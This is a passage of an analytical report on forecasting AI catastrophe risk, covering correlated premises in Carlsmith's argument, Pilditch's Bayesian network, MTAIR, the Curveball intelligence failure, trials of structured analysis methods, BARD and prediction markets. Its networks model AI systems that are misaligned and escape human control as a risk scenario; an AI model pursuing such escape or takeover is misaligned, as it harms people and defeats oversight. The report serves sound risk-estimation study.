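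Froolow answered that the geometric mean of odds is a reasonable default for pooling forecasts, and that the full distribution matters more than any single summary of it. The commenter accepted much of this, including the use of geometric means to pool experts' estimates of a single quantity. But Froolow had described the spread as a set of possible worlds, with a 33.2% chance that ours is one of the safe ones. For possible worlds, the weighted average from the start of this report applies, which gives 9.65%. The 1.6% fairly describes a typical synthetic forecast, but it is a poor basis for bets.

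The Modelling Transformative AI Risk project (MTAIR) later found the same pattern with Carlsmith's own numbers. When its members widened the uncertainty around each of his premises, the median of the product fell from 5% to about 0.75%, while the mean hardly moved. The mean of a product of independent quantities equals the product of their means, however uncertain each quantity is. The median falls because most of the results become very small and a few become large. If the model instead lists things that must all go right, the same extra uncertainty raises the median risk, so neither change in the median is evidence about AI.

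The technique came from work on why humanity has found no sign of other civilisations. The aim was to estimate the probability that the number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy is below one. That probability depends directly on the spread of the estimates, so including the spread mattered.

### When the steps move together

The rule about means requires the uncertain quantities to be independent. Suppose an argument has two steps, and the probability of each is either 0.1 or 0.9, with equal chance. If the two are independent, there are four equally likely products:

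(0.01 + 0.09 + 0.09 + 0.81) / 4 = 0.25

If they move together, so that both are low or both are high, only two products are possible:

(0.01 + 0.81) / 2 = 0.41

Each step averages 0.5 in both cases. The extra 0.16 is the covariance, which measures how much two quantities rise and fall together. With six such steps, the expected product is 1.6% if the steps are independent and 26.6% if they all move together.

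This also makes Yudkowsky's point about surprise precise. In the second case, a forecaster who sees the first step happen should become 90% confident that the probabilities are the high ones. The chance of the second step is then 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so the chance of both steps is 0.5 × 0.82 = 0.41. A forecaster who leaves the second step at 0.5 has multiplied correctly but failed to condition on the first step.

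The six premises of Carlsmith's argument may be positively correlated. Open Philanthropy asked several reviewers for their own estimates of the premises, and 13 of the 15 correlations between pairs are positive. For example, people who expect alignment to be hard also tend to expect that misaligned systems would succeed in taking over. This is only weak evidence, because there were few reviewers and the 15 correlations aren't independent. The correlations also measure disagreement between people, which may differ from one person's uncertainty. Still, a general belief such as "technology advances in sudden jumps" would plausibly affect estimates of several premises at once. MTAIR's members accept that the covariances are probably not zero, though their model assumes they are zero.

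### Pilditch's eleven nodes

Toby Pilditch, who specialises in modelling complicated inferences and says he is no expert on AI, also entered the Future Fund's competition. He replaced Carlsmith's six-step chain with a Bayesian network. These are his central values for 2070, with short names for the nodes.

| Node | Parents | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Feasible: AGI is affordable to build | none | 65% |
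| Design: a workable design exists | none | 65% |
| Opaque: its users can't see its dangerous features | none | 50% |
| Blind: they don't understand the setting they put it in | none | 40% |
| Exposed: that setting offers the means to cause a catastrophe | none | 20% |
| Misaligned: it has misaligned goals | Design, Blind | 80% with both, 60% with Design only, otherwise 0 |
| Uncontrolled: it can escape human control | Design, Blind | same as Misaligned |
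| Powerful: it could cause a catastrophe | Design, Exposed | 100% with both, otherwise 0 |
| Incentive: people want to build and deploy it | Misaligned, Uncontrolled, Powerful, Opaque | 80% if Opaque, otherwise from 1% to 80% depending on the dangers |
| Built: someone builds it | Feasible, Design, Incentive | 95% with all three, 50% without Incentive, otherwise 0 |
| Catastrophe | Misaligned, Uncontrolled, Powerful, Incentive, Built | 95% with all five, 10% without Incentive, otherwise 0 |

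The headline probability takes four steps to calculate by hand.

1. Given a workable design, the system is both misaligned and uncontrolled with probability 0.4 × 0.8² + 0.6 × 0.6² = 0.472.
2. The probability that a design exists and has all three dangerous properties is 0.65 × 0.472 × 0.2 = 6.1%.
3. For such a system, the incentive is 80% if its dangers are hidden and 1% if they are visible, which averages 40.5%.
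4. If the system is also feasible, the probability that someone builds it and it causes a catastrophe is 0.405 × 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.595 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.395.

Multiplying 6.1% by 0.65 and 0.395 gives 1.58%. Pilditch's published figure is slightly higher because he attached a margin of uncertainty to most inputs and ran the network on 10,000 random draws for each date. He reports 1.68% by 2070, with a standard deviation of 1.25 percentage points, and 6.53% by 2100, with a standard deviation of 4.32 points.

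The network also gives a probability of 31.55% that someone builds AGI by 2070, and 58.12% by 2100. If someone builds it, the risk of catastrophe is 5.32% by 2070 and 11.22% by 2100. The 2070 figures are consistent, since dividing the overall risk of catastrophe, 1.68%, by 31.55% gives 5.32%.

Incentive is a shared cause of Built and Catastrophe, so their probabilities can't be averaged separately and then multiplied. Averaged over a 40.5% probability of an incentive, a feasible system with all three dangerous properties has a 68% chance of being built, and a finished system has a 44% chance of causing a catastrophe. But once someone has built the system, the probability that there was an incentive rises to 56%, and the chance of catastrophe rises to 58%. The probability that the system is built and causes a catastrophe is therefore 0.395. Multiplying the two averages gives 0.303 instead,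 and a headline probability of 1.21%.

A chain of probabilities gives the same answer as the network if it uses 58% instead of 44%, so Pilditch goes too far in criticising chains for assuming a single path from cause to effect. The network's advantage is that it calculates the 58% automatically, while a person multiplying by hand has to notice that the 44% is wrong.

The network structure can't correct for badly chosen inputs, though. Carlsmith's 65% was already the probability that APS systems would be both possible and affordable. Pilditch entered 65% for affordability and another 65% for the design, as independent nodes, so the probability of both is 42%. This counts much of the same doubt about AI progress twice. If a single 65% covered both, the headline probability would be 2.43%.

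Pilditch's estimate also depends heavily on two numbers that little research supports. The first is the 20% for Exposed, which he singled out as needing more study. The result is proportional to it, so raising it to 50% would take the headline probability from 1.58% to 3.94%. The second is the 1% incentive to build and deploy a system that people know to be misaligned and beyond their control. Because this number is so low, the risk is 0.23% if users can see the dangers, compared with 2.92% if they can't. Carlsmith feared that competition, or a pandemic that only such a system could stop, would tempt some people to deploy it even if they strongly suspected the danger. A forecaster who agrees with him should enter much more than 1%. Inputs like these explain more of the gap between Pilditch's estimate and Carlsmith's than the switch to a network does.

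### A new parent and an old 80%

Before presenting the full network, Pilditch used a toy example to show why hidden assumptions matter. AGI is feasible with probability 30%, and if it is feasible, someone builds it with probability 80%. The probability that someone builds it is therefore 24%. He then added a second parent, an incentive to build, with a probability of 60%. Given feasibility, the chance of building is now 90% with an incentive and 5% without one:

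0.3 × (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.05) = 0.3 × 0.56 = 16.8%

Pilditch concluded that the original 24% was an overestimate because it left out the incentive. But the original 80% was the probability of building given feasibility, whatever the incentives turned out to be, so a careful forecaster would already have averaged over them. The new table implies 56% for the same quantity, which contradicts the 80%, and nothing in the example shows which is wrong. The 80% may have been a careless estimate, or the new entries may be too low. For instance, the new table would also give 80% if the chance of an incentive were 88%.

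Unpacking the estimate was still useful because it revealed a disagreement between two judgements the forecaster hadn't compared. But unpacking misleads a forecaster who assumes the more detailed version must be right. A later section works through repairing the old numbers when a model gains a parent.

### Carlsmith's argument inside a larger model

MTAIR built its version in Analytica, a program that runs calculations from a diagram of variables drawn by the user. The model has about 150 components. A user can set a slider for each of Carlsmith's premises or substitute the reviewers' estimates, whose median result is 9.15%. The model then combines this detailed argument with "outside views", estimates based on how similar claims have fared.

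The reviewers disagreed widely. MTAIR's members say that one expert on AI risk may give 15% where another gives 80%, a gap that is rare between two meteorologists forecasting rain. Their model fits a curve to the spread of answers for each premise and uses these curves to calculate the spread in the final risk estimate. With all the reviewers included, it implies that about 10% of experts would put the risk above 17%, and about 5% above 27%. Because the model treats the premises as independent, it probably underestimates how many experts are pessimistic about every premise, so the true shares could be higher.

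For the outside views, users consider five comparisons:

- Humans displaced other species, and more intelligent machines might displace humans.
- Most past predictions of human extinction were wrong.
- It would be a remarkable coincidence to live in the most important century in history.
- Long-range forecasts have a patchy record.
- People often overestimate how far a new technology will change the world.

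Users then choose how to weight these comparisons against Carlsmith's argument. Workshop participants suggested equal weights. No data settle this choice, or Robins's choice to give the superforecasters a 60% weight.

This arrangement risks double counting. Carlsmith had already tried to allow for outside-view doubts when he chose his probabilities. He worried that detailed visions of the future are generally wrong, and that most of the people he discussed the subject with were unusually concerned about it. A user who averages his 5% with a sceptical outside view discounts it a second time for the same reasons. The comparisons also overlap, since three of the five are about the poor record of some kind of prediction.

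MTAIR's members write that AI safety has, by some counts, as many as five partly overlapping worldviews, each focused on different dangers, so counting the arguments for a conclusion is a bad way to measure its support. They hope to treat several detailed models as competing experts, but so far they have included only Carlsmith's. To add another, they would need to record the assumptions that the two models share. For example, if both depend on alignment being hard, news of an alignment failure should change the estimates of both, but a simple average of two separate models has no shared node to link those changes.

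Definitions cause further trouble because the model requires a probability for APS systems, while most published forecasts are about transformative AI or AGI. Transformative AI is defined by how much it changes the world, while forecasters often define AGI by tests, such as whether a system can pass for human under hostile questioning. A system could match people at everything that takes them less than a minute and still be unable to plan a takeover. Experts also disagree about the order in which the three will arrive. Daniel Kokotajlo has argued that APS systems will probably come before transformative AI and perhaps before AGI, whereas Matthew Barnett expects AGI first. If a forecaster finds an 80% estimate for AGI by 2070 and enters it for premise 1 in place of Carlsmith's 65%, the headline probability rises from 5.1% to 6.3%. The whole increase is drift, because the new estimate is for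 a different kind of system.

Premise 3 was ambiguous as well. The workshop's participants took it to mean that at least one misaligned system would exist somewhere. That leaves open whether other developers have aligned systems that could help with defence, which affects premises 4 and 5. Some participants wanted to split the premise into two, with one probability for whether somebody builds a misaligned system and another for how hard it is to build an aligned one.

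### Extracting networks with language models

Building such models by hand is slow. *AMTAIR* describes a later attempt to automate the work with language models, including GPT-4 and Claude. The software first has a language model list a text's claims and the arrows between them. It then generates a question for each probability the network needs, and a language model answers from the text where it can and estimates where it can't.

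The software turned Carlsmith's report into a network of 23 nodes and 29 arrows in minutes, and generated over 100 questions about probabilities. Carlsmith's main argument gives only six probabilities, so the finished network consists mostly of a language model's guesses about what he might think. It would be a mistake to quote its details as his views.

The developer has not yet systematically tested the software's accuracy. In the most informative check, two people independently turned another paper on AI and existential risk into networks. They agreed almost completely on the main nodes and arrows, but some of their conditional probabilities differed by as much as 30 percentage points. This suggests that readers can recover the structure of an argument more reliably than its numbers, but it doesn't establish how accurately the software does either. Each person needed four to six hours,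 while the software took less than two minutes on the same paper.

The printed examples contain errors that a coherence check would catch. In the extract from the Carlsmith network, the probability of human disempowerment is 20.8%, and the probability of an existential catastrophe is 95% given disempowerment and zero without it. These figures imply a 19.8% chance of catastrophe, but the extract gives 5%. The mistake is in the 20.8%, which is the product of the probabilities of Carlsmith's first three premises. The probability of disempowerment should be the product of the first five, which is 5.4%.

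Even the three-node demonstration, about rain, a sprinkler and wet grass, has a similar fault. Its tables imply a 32% chance that the sprinkler is on and a 45% chance that the grass is wet, but the printed probabilities are the other way round. Each pair of probabilities adds up to 1, so checking only the sums would miss the error. The software would have to calculate each node's overall probability from its parents and compare it with the stored number.

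## Intelligence analysis: repeated sources and tests of structured methods

A coherence check can catch swapped probabilities, but it can't reveal that several pieces of evidence came from the same person. US intelligence agencies missed this kind of repetition before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and official inquiries later documented the mistake in detail. The agencies mostly worked in words instead of probabilities, but AI forecasters face the same problem when ten alarming articles appear in a month and they have to decide how many separate pieces of evidence the articles provide.

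### One source and almost a hundred reports

In October 2002 US intelligence agencies concluded with high confidence that Iraq had biological weapons and that it had mobile facilities for producing them. Both conclusions were wrong. The *Case Study* by the WMD Commission, which President George W. Bush set up to investigate the failure, traces them largely to an Iraqi chemical engineer code-named Curveball. The National Security Archive (2007), a research organisation in Washington, gives his name as Rafid Ahmed Alwan.

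According to the Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’*, Germany's intelligence service controlled Curveball and passed his information to the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), part of the Pentagon. Between January 2000 and September 2001 the DIA sent almost 100 of his reports to other agencies, but it never tried to establish whether he was truthful. Its officials told the commission that they only passed information along, and that a source counted as validated if analysts found his information credible. The analysts found Curveball's information credible partly because it fitted what they already believed.

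The analysts' language grew more confident as the reports accumulated. In the late 1990s they had written that Iraq could have biological weapons. In a December 2000 report, they still mentioned that the new information came from a single source and that they could not confirm it. By October 2001 CIA analysts judged that Iraq was continuing to produce at least three biological agents, and in September 2002 the agency's director told senators "we know" that Iraq had mobile production units.

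By then the agencies believed that three other people had corroborated Curveball.

| Source | Reports on mobile facilities | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| Curveball | almost 100 | The CIA declared his reporting fabricated and recalled it in May 2004 |
| An asylum seeker | 1 | He contradicted his own account in October 2003, but the DIA never recalled the report |
| A source from the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group | 1 | The DIA issued a notice in May 2002 that he was a fabricator, but analysts used his report again from July |
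| A source whose details are classified | 1 | The commission found him problematic too |

The October 2002 estimate attributed the claim to "multiple sensitive sources". That was literally true, but the WMD Commission criticised the wording for hiding how much the claim depended on one man, Curveball. Even some senior CIA officers didn't know how much depended on him. One division chief said a foreign intelligence officer had warned him that Curveball might be a fabricator. He passed the warning on but thought it "no big deal", because he assumed the agencies had plenty of other evidence. The commission found a similar problem in the President's Daily Brief, a set of short articles the president receives each morning. Several articles on one topic can seem to confirm each other even if they all use the same source.

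Some of the corroboration was circular. At a meeting in December 2002, a CIA analyst argued that other information supported Curveball. An operations officer replied that it showed only that he had been to the place he described, and that he could have learned some of the rest from public material. If he had, a match between his account and public material was no evidence of inside knowledge. After the invasion, US-led forces found two trailers, and CIA analysts presented them as probable weapons plants. From photographs, Curveball identified components like those he had described. The trailers were supposed to corroborate his account, but the case that they were weapons plants now relied partly on his word. Investigators later concluded that the trailers almost certainly made hydrogen.

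Evidence against the claim had little effect. Satellite images showed a wall across the route that Curveball said the trailers took, and analysts suggested that Iraq had put up a temporary structure to deceive them. A CIA memorandum cited years of fruitless searches by United Nations inspectors as a sign that the facilities were well hidden. But failing to find a facility has to lower the probability that the facilities exist if finding one would raise it. Suppose a search would succeed 30% of the time if the facilities existed and never if they didn't. A failed search then has a Bayes factor of 0.7. Ten independent failures would multiply the odds that the facilities exist by about 0.03, though searches that could miss them for the same reason would lower the odds less.

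The agencies also based new conclusions on uncertain ones without carrying the uncertainty forward, which the WMD Commission's *List of Findings and Recommendations* calls "layering". One analyst told investigators that much of the confidence about chemical weapons came from the confidence about biological weapons. In an invented example, suppose there is a 70% chance that Iraq has biological weapons, and that the chance it has chemical weapons is 80% if it has biological ones and 30% if it doesn't. The overall chance that it has chemical weapons is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 65%, but an analyst who treats the biological weapons as established will put it at 80%.

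### Two reports that may be one

The right weight for a repeated report can be calculated. Suppose a claim has a prior probability of 10%, or odds of 1/9. A source reports it with probability 0.8 if it is true and 0.2 if it is false. The report has a Bayes factor of 4, which raises the odds to 4/9 and the probability to 31%.

Now a second report arrives, also with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 when taken alone. If the two sources are independent, the factors multiply to 16, and the probability of the claim rises to 64%. If the second source copied the first, the second report was certain to appear whether or not the claim was true, so its factor is 1 and the probability stays at 31%.

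Often the forecaster doesn't know whether a report is a copy. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the second source repeats whatever the first one says, and otherwise it reports independently. Given the first report, the probability of the second is:

if the claim is true: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9

if the claim is false: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6

The second report therefore has a factor of 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5. Together the reports have a factor of 4 × 1.5 = 6, and the probability of the claim is 40%.

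| Chance that the second source copies | Factor of the second report | Combined factor | Probability of the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4 | 16 | 64% |
| 10% | 2.9 | 11.7 | 57% |
| 50% | 1.5 | 6 | 40% |
| 100% | 1 | 4 | 31% |

Even a 10% chance of copying removes more than a quarter of the second report's factor. With a 50% chance, the correct probability is 40%, not the 47% that comes from averaging 31% (if the report is copied) and 64% (if it is independent). The average is too high because copied reports always agree, while independent ones sometimes don't, so agreement is evidence of copying. In this example, it raises the chance that the second report is a copy from 50% to 72%. Weighting 31% by 0.72 and 64% by 0.28 gives 40%.

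The general rule is to weigh each report given the reports already counted:

factor of a new report = P(new report | claim true, earlier reports) / P(new report | claim false, earlier reports)

Multiplying these factors in any order gives the right total. The rule also covers reports that are stronger evidence together than they are separately. If two rivals usually contradict each other, their agreement on a claim may justify a factor above 16.

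In an extreme case, one person reports the same claim a hundred times. If there is a 20% chance that this person would invent the claim if it were false, and would then keep repeating it, the probability of getting all hundred reports is still 0.2 if the claim is false. That probability is at most 1 if the claim is true, so the reports' combined factor can't exceed 5. Only evidence from outside the source, or a test that a liar would probably fail, can raise the total further. Treating the reports as independent, with a factor of 4 each, would instead give a combined factor of 4^100, a number with 61 digits.

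### Tracing and withdrawing evidence

A forecaster who has counted evidence correctly may still have to remove it later. For illustration, if each of the four sources on mobile facilities multiplies the odds by 4 and they are treated as independent, together they raise the probability from 10% to 97%. Removing the exile group's source, which the agencies could have done before October 2002, lowers it to 88%. Removing Curveball as well lowers it to 64%, then removing the asylum seeker lowers it to 31%, and removing the last source returns it to 10%. These removals are possible only if somebody knows which conclusions relied on which source.

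The agencies lacked such a system. The DIA warned readers about the exile group's source in its notice but left his report in circulation, and two months later the report was back in use. Secretary of State Colin Powell relied on it in his February 2003 speech to the United Nations, and nobody told him that the source had been judged a fabricator. The WMD Commission wrote that a uniform requirement to recall or reissue discredited reports could have prevented this.

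The WMD Commission recommended that analysts carefully source every assessment and conclusion, and let readers see the sourcing whenever security permits. It also recommended that agencies keep a sourced copy of every analysis, so that readers can find the underlying intelligence and identify any analysis that used a report that was later changed. A third recommendation asked the CIA to standardise how the agencies check human sources. Tracing sources would have shown officials how much they needed to check Curveball, but would not have exposed him by itself.

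A personal risk model can keep a simple version of this record. For each piece of evidence, the forecaster notes:

- what somebody observed, and who observed it first
- how the news reached the forecaster
- which nodes it changed, and by what Bayes factor given the evidence already counted
- any later correction or withdrawal

The laboratory test from the start of this report had a Bayes factor of 2 and raised the probability of a misaligned leading system from 30% to 46%. The forecaster records a news story about the same test under the same original source, with a factor of 1. If the laboratory withdraws the result, the forecaster divides the odds by 2 and returns to 30%. A forecaster who had counted the paper and the story separately would have reached 63%. Removing only the paper would then leave the probability at 46%, with no evidence for the increase from 30%.

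### Analysis of Competing Hypotheses

The failures over Iraq and the September 11 attacks led Western governments to promote structured analytic techniques, which are set procedures for reasoning about evidence. One of the best known is Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), developed by Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran. It is meant to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to look for support for a favoured idea and neglect evidence against it. An analyst using ACH follows eight steps:

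1. List all the plausible hypotheses.
2. List the important evidence.
3. Draw a matrix with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each piece of evidence. Rate how consistent each piece is with each hypothesis, from −2 (highly inconsistent) to 2 (highly consistent).
4. Remove evidence that doesn't help to distinguish the hypotheses.
5. Add up only the negative ratings in each column. The hypothesis with the least inconsistency is provisionally the most likely.
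6. Check whether the conclusion would change if a few crucial pieces of evidence were wrong or had another meaning.
7. Report the relative likelihood of all the hypotheses.
8. List future observations that would support or undermine the conclusion.

Related evidence can enter the matrix more than once in steps 2 and 3. Here is a small matrix for the mobile facilities, with invented ratings.

| Evidence | Iraq has them | Iraq doesn't |
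|---|---|---|
| Curveball describes the trailers | 2 | −2 |
| Curveball describes how they work | 2 | −2 |
| Curveball describes an accident | 2 | −2 |
| A wall blocks the trailers' route | −2 | 1 |
| Searches find nothing | −1 | 2 |
| **Sum of negative ratings** | **−3** | **−6** |

The matrix favours the facilities. If the analyst puts Curveball's three accounts in one row rated −2, the second column's total becomes −2 and the matrix favours their absence. Step 4 won't remove the extra rows, because each one distinguishes the hypotheses on its own. Step 6 helps only if the analyst asks what would happen if Curveball were lying, and removes all three rows at once. An analyst who tests one row at a time still gets −3 against −4, and wrongly concludes that the result is robust.

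The scoring rule also ignores all positive ratings, so a hypothesis rated 2, 2, 2, 2 and −2 loses to one rated 0, 0, 1, 0 and −1. If ratings of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 mean that a piece of evidence has a probability of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 under the hypothesis, multiplying the probabilities makes the evidence as a whole 2.5 times as likely under the hypothesis that lost.

The result can also depend on how freely an analyst uses the lowest rating. Suppose five pieces of evidence count mildly against one hypothesis, giving it a score of −5, and three somewhat stronger pieces count against another. The second hypothesis scores −6 if the analyst rates each of those three pieces −2, but −3 if the analyst rates each −1. Two analysts who agree about the evidence can therefore rank the hypotheses in opposite orders.

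### Fifty analysts and four tribes

Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, tested ACH on 50 analysts at a British intelligence organisation who had an average of 14 months' experience. The researchers randomly assigned 25 analysts to half a day of ACH training and told them to use the method. The other 25 worked however they liked and received the training afterwards.

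The analysts had to decide which of four fictional tribes a man belonged to. The Acanda made up 5% of the population, the Bango 20%, the Conda 30% and the Dengo 45%. The analysts received 12 facts about him, such as his languages and whether he had a job. They were also told what percentage of each tribe had each characteristic. By Bayes' rule, he was most likely Conda (46%), followed by Dengo (31%), Bango (15%) and Acanda (8%).

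Those answers treat the 12 facts as independent within each tribe. Real facts would overlap, since education and income, for example, tend to go together. The experiment therefore tests how people combine evidence when nothing is double counted, and it can't show whether ACH reduces or worsens double counting.

The 25 trained analysts did some things better. Twenty-three identified all the relevant evidence, compared with 17 in the untrained group. Twenty took some account of how well each fact distinguished the tribes, compared with eight. Fifteen checked how sensitive their conclusion was to changes, compared with one.

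The trained analysts often departed from the method. Only five followed the rule of using inconsistent evidence alone, and nine reached a final conclusion that didn't match their own matrix. Only three used the tribes' population shares, compared with 13 of the untrained analysts. ACH has no instruction to use such base rates, which mattered a great deal here. Dividing the correct probabilities by the population shares shows that the 12 facts alone supported Acanda and Conda about equally. Conda is far more likely because there are six times as many of them.

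The training made no detectable difference to the conclusions. Nine of the 25 trained analysts chose the right tribe, and so did eight of the 24 untrained analysts who gave an answer. Random guessing would have been right a quarter of the time. One trained analyst ranked all four tribes correctly, as did two of the 16 untrained analysts who gave a complete ranking.

The same 50 analysts also gave numerical probabilities, which Dhami and Mandel had analysed with another colleague in a 2018 paper. The two papers therefore describe the same experiment and aren't independent tests of ACH.

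| | Correct value | ACH | No ACH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the four tribes' probabilities | 100% | 177% | 154% |
| Average error per probability, in percentage points | 0 | 26 | 21 |
| Correlation between the analyst's ranking and the correct one | 1 | 0.29 | 0.24 |

Both groups gave badly incoherent probabilities. But when the researchers asked only whether the man belonged to a friendly or a hostile tribe, the two answers added up to about 100% on average. People tend to give too much total probability to a list of detailed possibilities, which is a particular danger when people keep splitting a risk model's nodes. The analysts who didn't use ACH had sums closer to 100% and smaller average errors, while those who did had a slightly better ranking correlation, but with only 25 people in each group these differences could easily be chance. The results give no reason to think that ACH improves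 probabilities, and only weak evidence that it makes them worse.

One result strongly favoured ACH. Its users' ratings of how useful each fact was had an average correlation of 0.68 with a mathematical measure of usefulness, compared with 0.17 for non-users. But those who rated the facts best were hardly more accurate about the tribes. The researchers tentatively suggest that ACH gets analysts to compare evidence carefully but then gives them a poor rule for combining it.

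Correcting the analysts' probabilities afterwards helped more than the training did. The average error across both groups was 23 percentage points. Replacing each analyst's four probabilities with the nearest set that adds up to 100% cut the error to 15 points. Dividing each probability by the analyst's total instead cut it to 13. Averaging the corrected answers of all 50 analysts reduced the error to 9 points, and most of the benefit of averaging came from the first three people.

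These gains are real but less impressive than they look. Correction also cut the error of randomly generated answers, from 33 points to 21. Ignoring all the evidence and giving every tribe 25% would have produced an error of 13.5 points, and copying the population shares printed in the task would have produced an error of 9.5. After correction, the typical analyst did no better than the 25% answer, and the pooled judgement of 50 analysts was about as accurate as the population shares.

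### The case for ACH

The analysts received little training in ACH and most of them ignored its central scoring rule, so the experiment tested the method as people use it, not as Heuer designed it. The result still matters because organisations need methods that people will follow. Stricter use of the rule also seems unlikely to have made the probabilities more accurate, since the rule discards evidence that supports a hypothesis.

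Another objection is that real intelligence problems are much messier, with unreliable sources and hypotheses that nobody has listed. Dhami and colleagues reply that they see no reason for a method that fails on an easy task to succeed on a harder one. Their reply is convincing for combining evidence, but less so for the first step of ACH, listing the hypotheses. The analysts in the experiment received a complete list of tribes, and 48 of the 50 identified all four hypotheses, so there was almost no room for improvement. The WMD Commission found that before the Iraq war, the agencies had never considered whether Saddam Hussein might have destroyed his weapons. A method that made analysts list that possibility could have been valuable, even with a bad scoring rule.

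Heuer also recommended ACH for group work, where a shared matrix can help people see why they disagree and make the argument less personal. There is little evidence on this. In one small experiment, nine groups of three students used a collaborative version, and confirmation bias persisted, especially in groups whose members started with similar beliefs. Every group used ACH, so the experiment can't show whether it reduced the bias. In another experiment, with 24 participants, ACH reduced confirmation bias among people without analysis experience but not among those with it, partly because the experienced group was less biased to begin with.

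For a personal risk model, the sensible compromise is to keep listing the hypotheses and comparing each piece of evidence across all of them, but to use conditional probabilities instead of ratings. Each row then gives the probability of one piece of evidence under each hypothesis, given the evidence in the rows above. The forecaster starts with the base rate for each hypothesis and multiplies it by the probabilities in that hypothesis's column.

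### BARD: separate networks, then comparison

A Bayesian network can do that multiplication automatically. BARD (Bayesian Argumentation via Delphi) is an online system for people with no previous experience of these networks. IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, funded its development. In *BARD*, Nicholson, Korb and colleagues (2020) describe a six-step process: explore the problem, choose the variables, draw the arrows, enter the probabilities, test the network on specific scenarios, and write a report.

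BARD's group procedure adapts the Delphi method, in which anonymous participants give answers, see other people's, and revise their own. At each step, analysts work alone and can see the others' work only after publishing their own. They then discuss the differences and revise, and a facilitator may combine their work into a group network. Analysts can also return to earlier steps and build the network gradually.

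Working alone first matters because forecasters can copy each other too. Suppose one person estimates 40% and another, working independently, would estimate 10%, for an average of 25%. If the second person sees the 40% first and moves halfway towards it, they write 25%, and the average becomes 32.5%. The first person's opinion now has three-quarters of the weight, although the group appears to have weighted both people equally.

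A training problem shows how a network handles related evidence. About 1% of swimmers at a competition take a banned drug. A test is positive for 95% of those who do and 2% of those who don't, so each positive result has a Bayes factor of 47.5. One positive sample raises the probability that a swimmer cheated to 32.4%, and a second raises it to 95.8%. Then her doctor confirms that she was taking a permitted medicine that can cause positive results. This shared cause could have produced both results without any cheating, so the probability falls to 49.2%. The two results now have a combined factor of about 96 instead of more than 2,200.

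The network gives the right answer only because somebody included the medicine. Nicholson and colleagues also stress recording where each part of a model came from and how reliable that source is, which they say people often undervalue. BARD has a place for these records, but no standard for them exists.

### What the BARD experiments measured

*Individuals vs. BARD* (Korb et al., 2020) reports the main test of the whole system. The researchers recruited 256 adults, mostly through Monash University in Australia and social media, and randomly assigned 198 to 25 BARD teams and 58 to work alone with Google's office software. Over five weeks the participants worked on three problems. Markers awarded points for correct answers and for specific observations in the explanations.

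The researchers measured effects with Glass' Δ, the difference between the average scores divided by the comparison group's standard deviation. By convention, 0.8 is already a large effect.

| Problem | Main difficulty | Effect (Glass' Δ) |
|---|---|---|
| Smoking and Cancer | Introductory | 1.6 |
| Kernel Error | One cause explains away another | 2.2 |
| Cyberattack | Evidence from related sources | 1.4 |

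The BARD teams earned 41% of the available points on average, and the individuals earned 17%. For a fairer comparison, the researchers taught the individuals to calculate probabilities with pen and paper. Some of the best performers in that group also seem to have used Bayesian tools, against the rules. To check for bias, the researchers disguised some reports as coming from the other group, and they found no sign that this changed the marks.

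Korb and colleagues compared teams that had a complete system with individuals who didn't, so their results can't separate the effect of the networks from that of teamwork, the training or the report template. They chose this comparison because intelligence analysts usually work alone. About half the participants dropped out, and the analysis of the Cyberattack problem included only 21 teams and 23 individuals. Dropouts had also ended a larger independent test, organised by IARPA, before it produced any useful results.

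Two smaller experiments also showed positive effects. One compared individuals using a version of BARD without the group features with individuals using Microsoft Word. The BARD users earned 48% of the points and the Word users 32%, an effect size of 0.8. Because everyone worked alone, this is better evidence that the networks themselves help, although the BARD users also had templates and other aids.

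Korb and colleagues suggest that the effect was larger in the team experiment, 1.7 on average compared with 0.8, partly because participants worked in groups. The scores provide little support for this. The teams scored lower than the solo BARD users, 41% compared with 48%, and the gap to the comparison group was wider because that group scored 17%, compared with 32% in the solo experiment. The solo experiment also took place in a laboratory with bonuses for good performance, and its participants may have been more able, so comparing the two experiments provides only weak evidence about teamwork.

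The other small experiment tested revision directly. Participants chose variables for a problem and drew arrows between them, then saw structures that were presented as their group members' work. After rating these, they revised their own structures, which improved, with effects between 0.5 and 1.3. But the researchers had selected the structures in advance and supplied a list of possible variables. A real group might offer worse suggestions, and its members would first have to think of the variables themselves.

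The Cyberattack problem is the most relevant to double counting. In earlier experiments with it, the BARD team's psychologists had found that people struggle to combine evidence from related sources even when they have exact figures for how the sources are related. Korb and colleagues expected BARD's advantage to grow in the problem's second part, which added this difficulty, but it stayed about the same. BARD's users still did better than the comparison group, though the experiment doesn't show that BARD is especially good at preventing double counting.

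All three problems also gave participants the exact probabilities, including those describing how the evidence was related. Participants had to build the right structure and enter the numbers correctly, but never had to estimate how likely one source was to have copied another. Forecasters of AI risk usually have to make that estimate themselves, and the BARD experiments did not test how well the system would help them do it.

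## DAGGRE and SciCast: prediction markets that kept linked estimates consistent

BARD's analysts built separate networks and then compared them. George Mason University in Virginia ran two public websites, also funded by IARPA, where thousands of people edited a shared network. DAGGRE (short for Decomposition-Based Aggregation) covered world events from October 2011 to May 2013, and SciCast covered science and technology from November 2013 to 2015. Anyone could sign up, choose a question and change its probability. After every change, software adjusted the linked questions so that all the probabilities still belonged to one joint distribution.

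DAGGRE and SciCast were prediction markets. In an ordinary prediction market, people trade tickets that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 75 cents implies a probability of 75%. Each event has its own market, so the prices of related events can easily contradict each other. In *Combinatorial Information Market Design* (2003), the economist Robin Hanson proposed a market in which people could bet on every combination of a set of variables. He later worked on both projects.

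### The logarithmic market scoring rule

Users of DAGGRE and SciCast traded with a market maker, a program that accepts any trade the user can afford. They didn't see tickets or prices. They saw a probability and typed in a new one, which Laskey, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Graphical Model Market Maker for Combinatorial Prediction Markets*, call an edit. The logarithmic market scoring rule determines what each edit earns once the outcome is known:

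points gained = b × ln(new probability of the actual outcome / old probability of the actual outcome)

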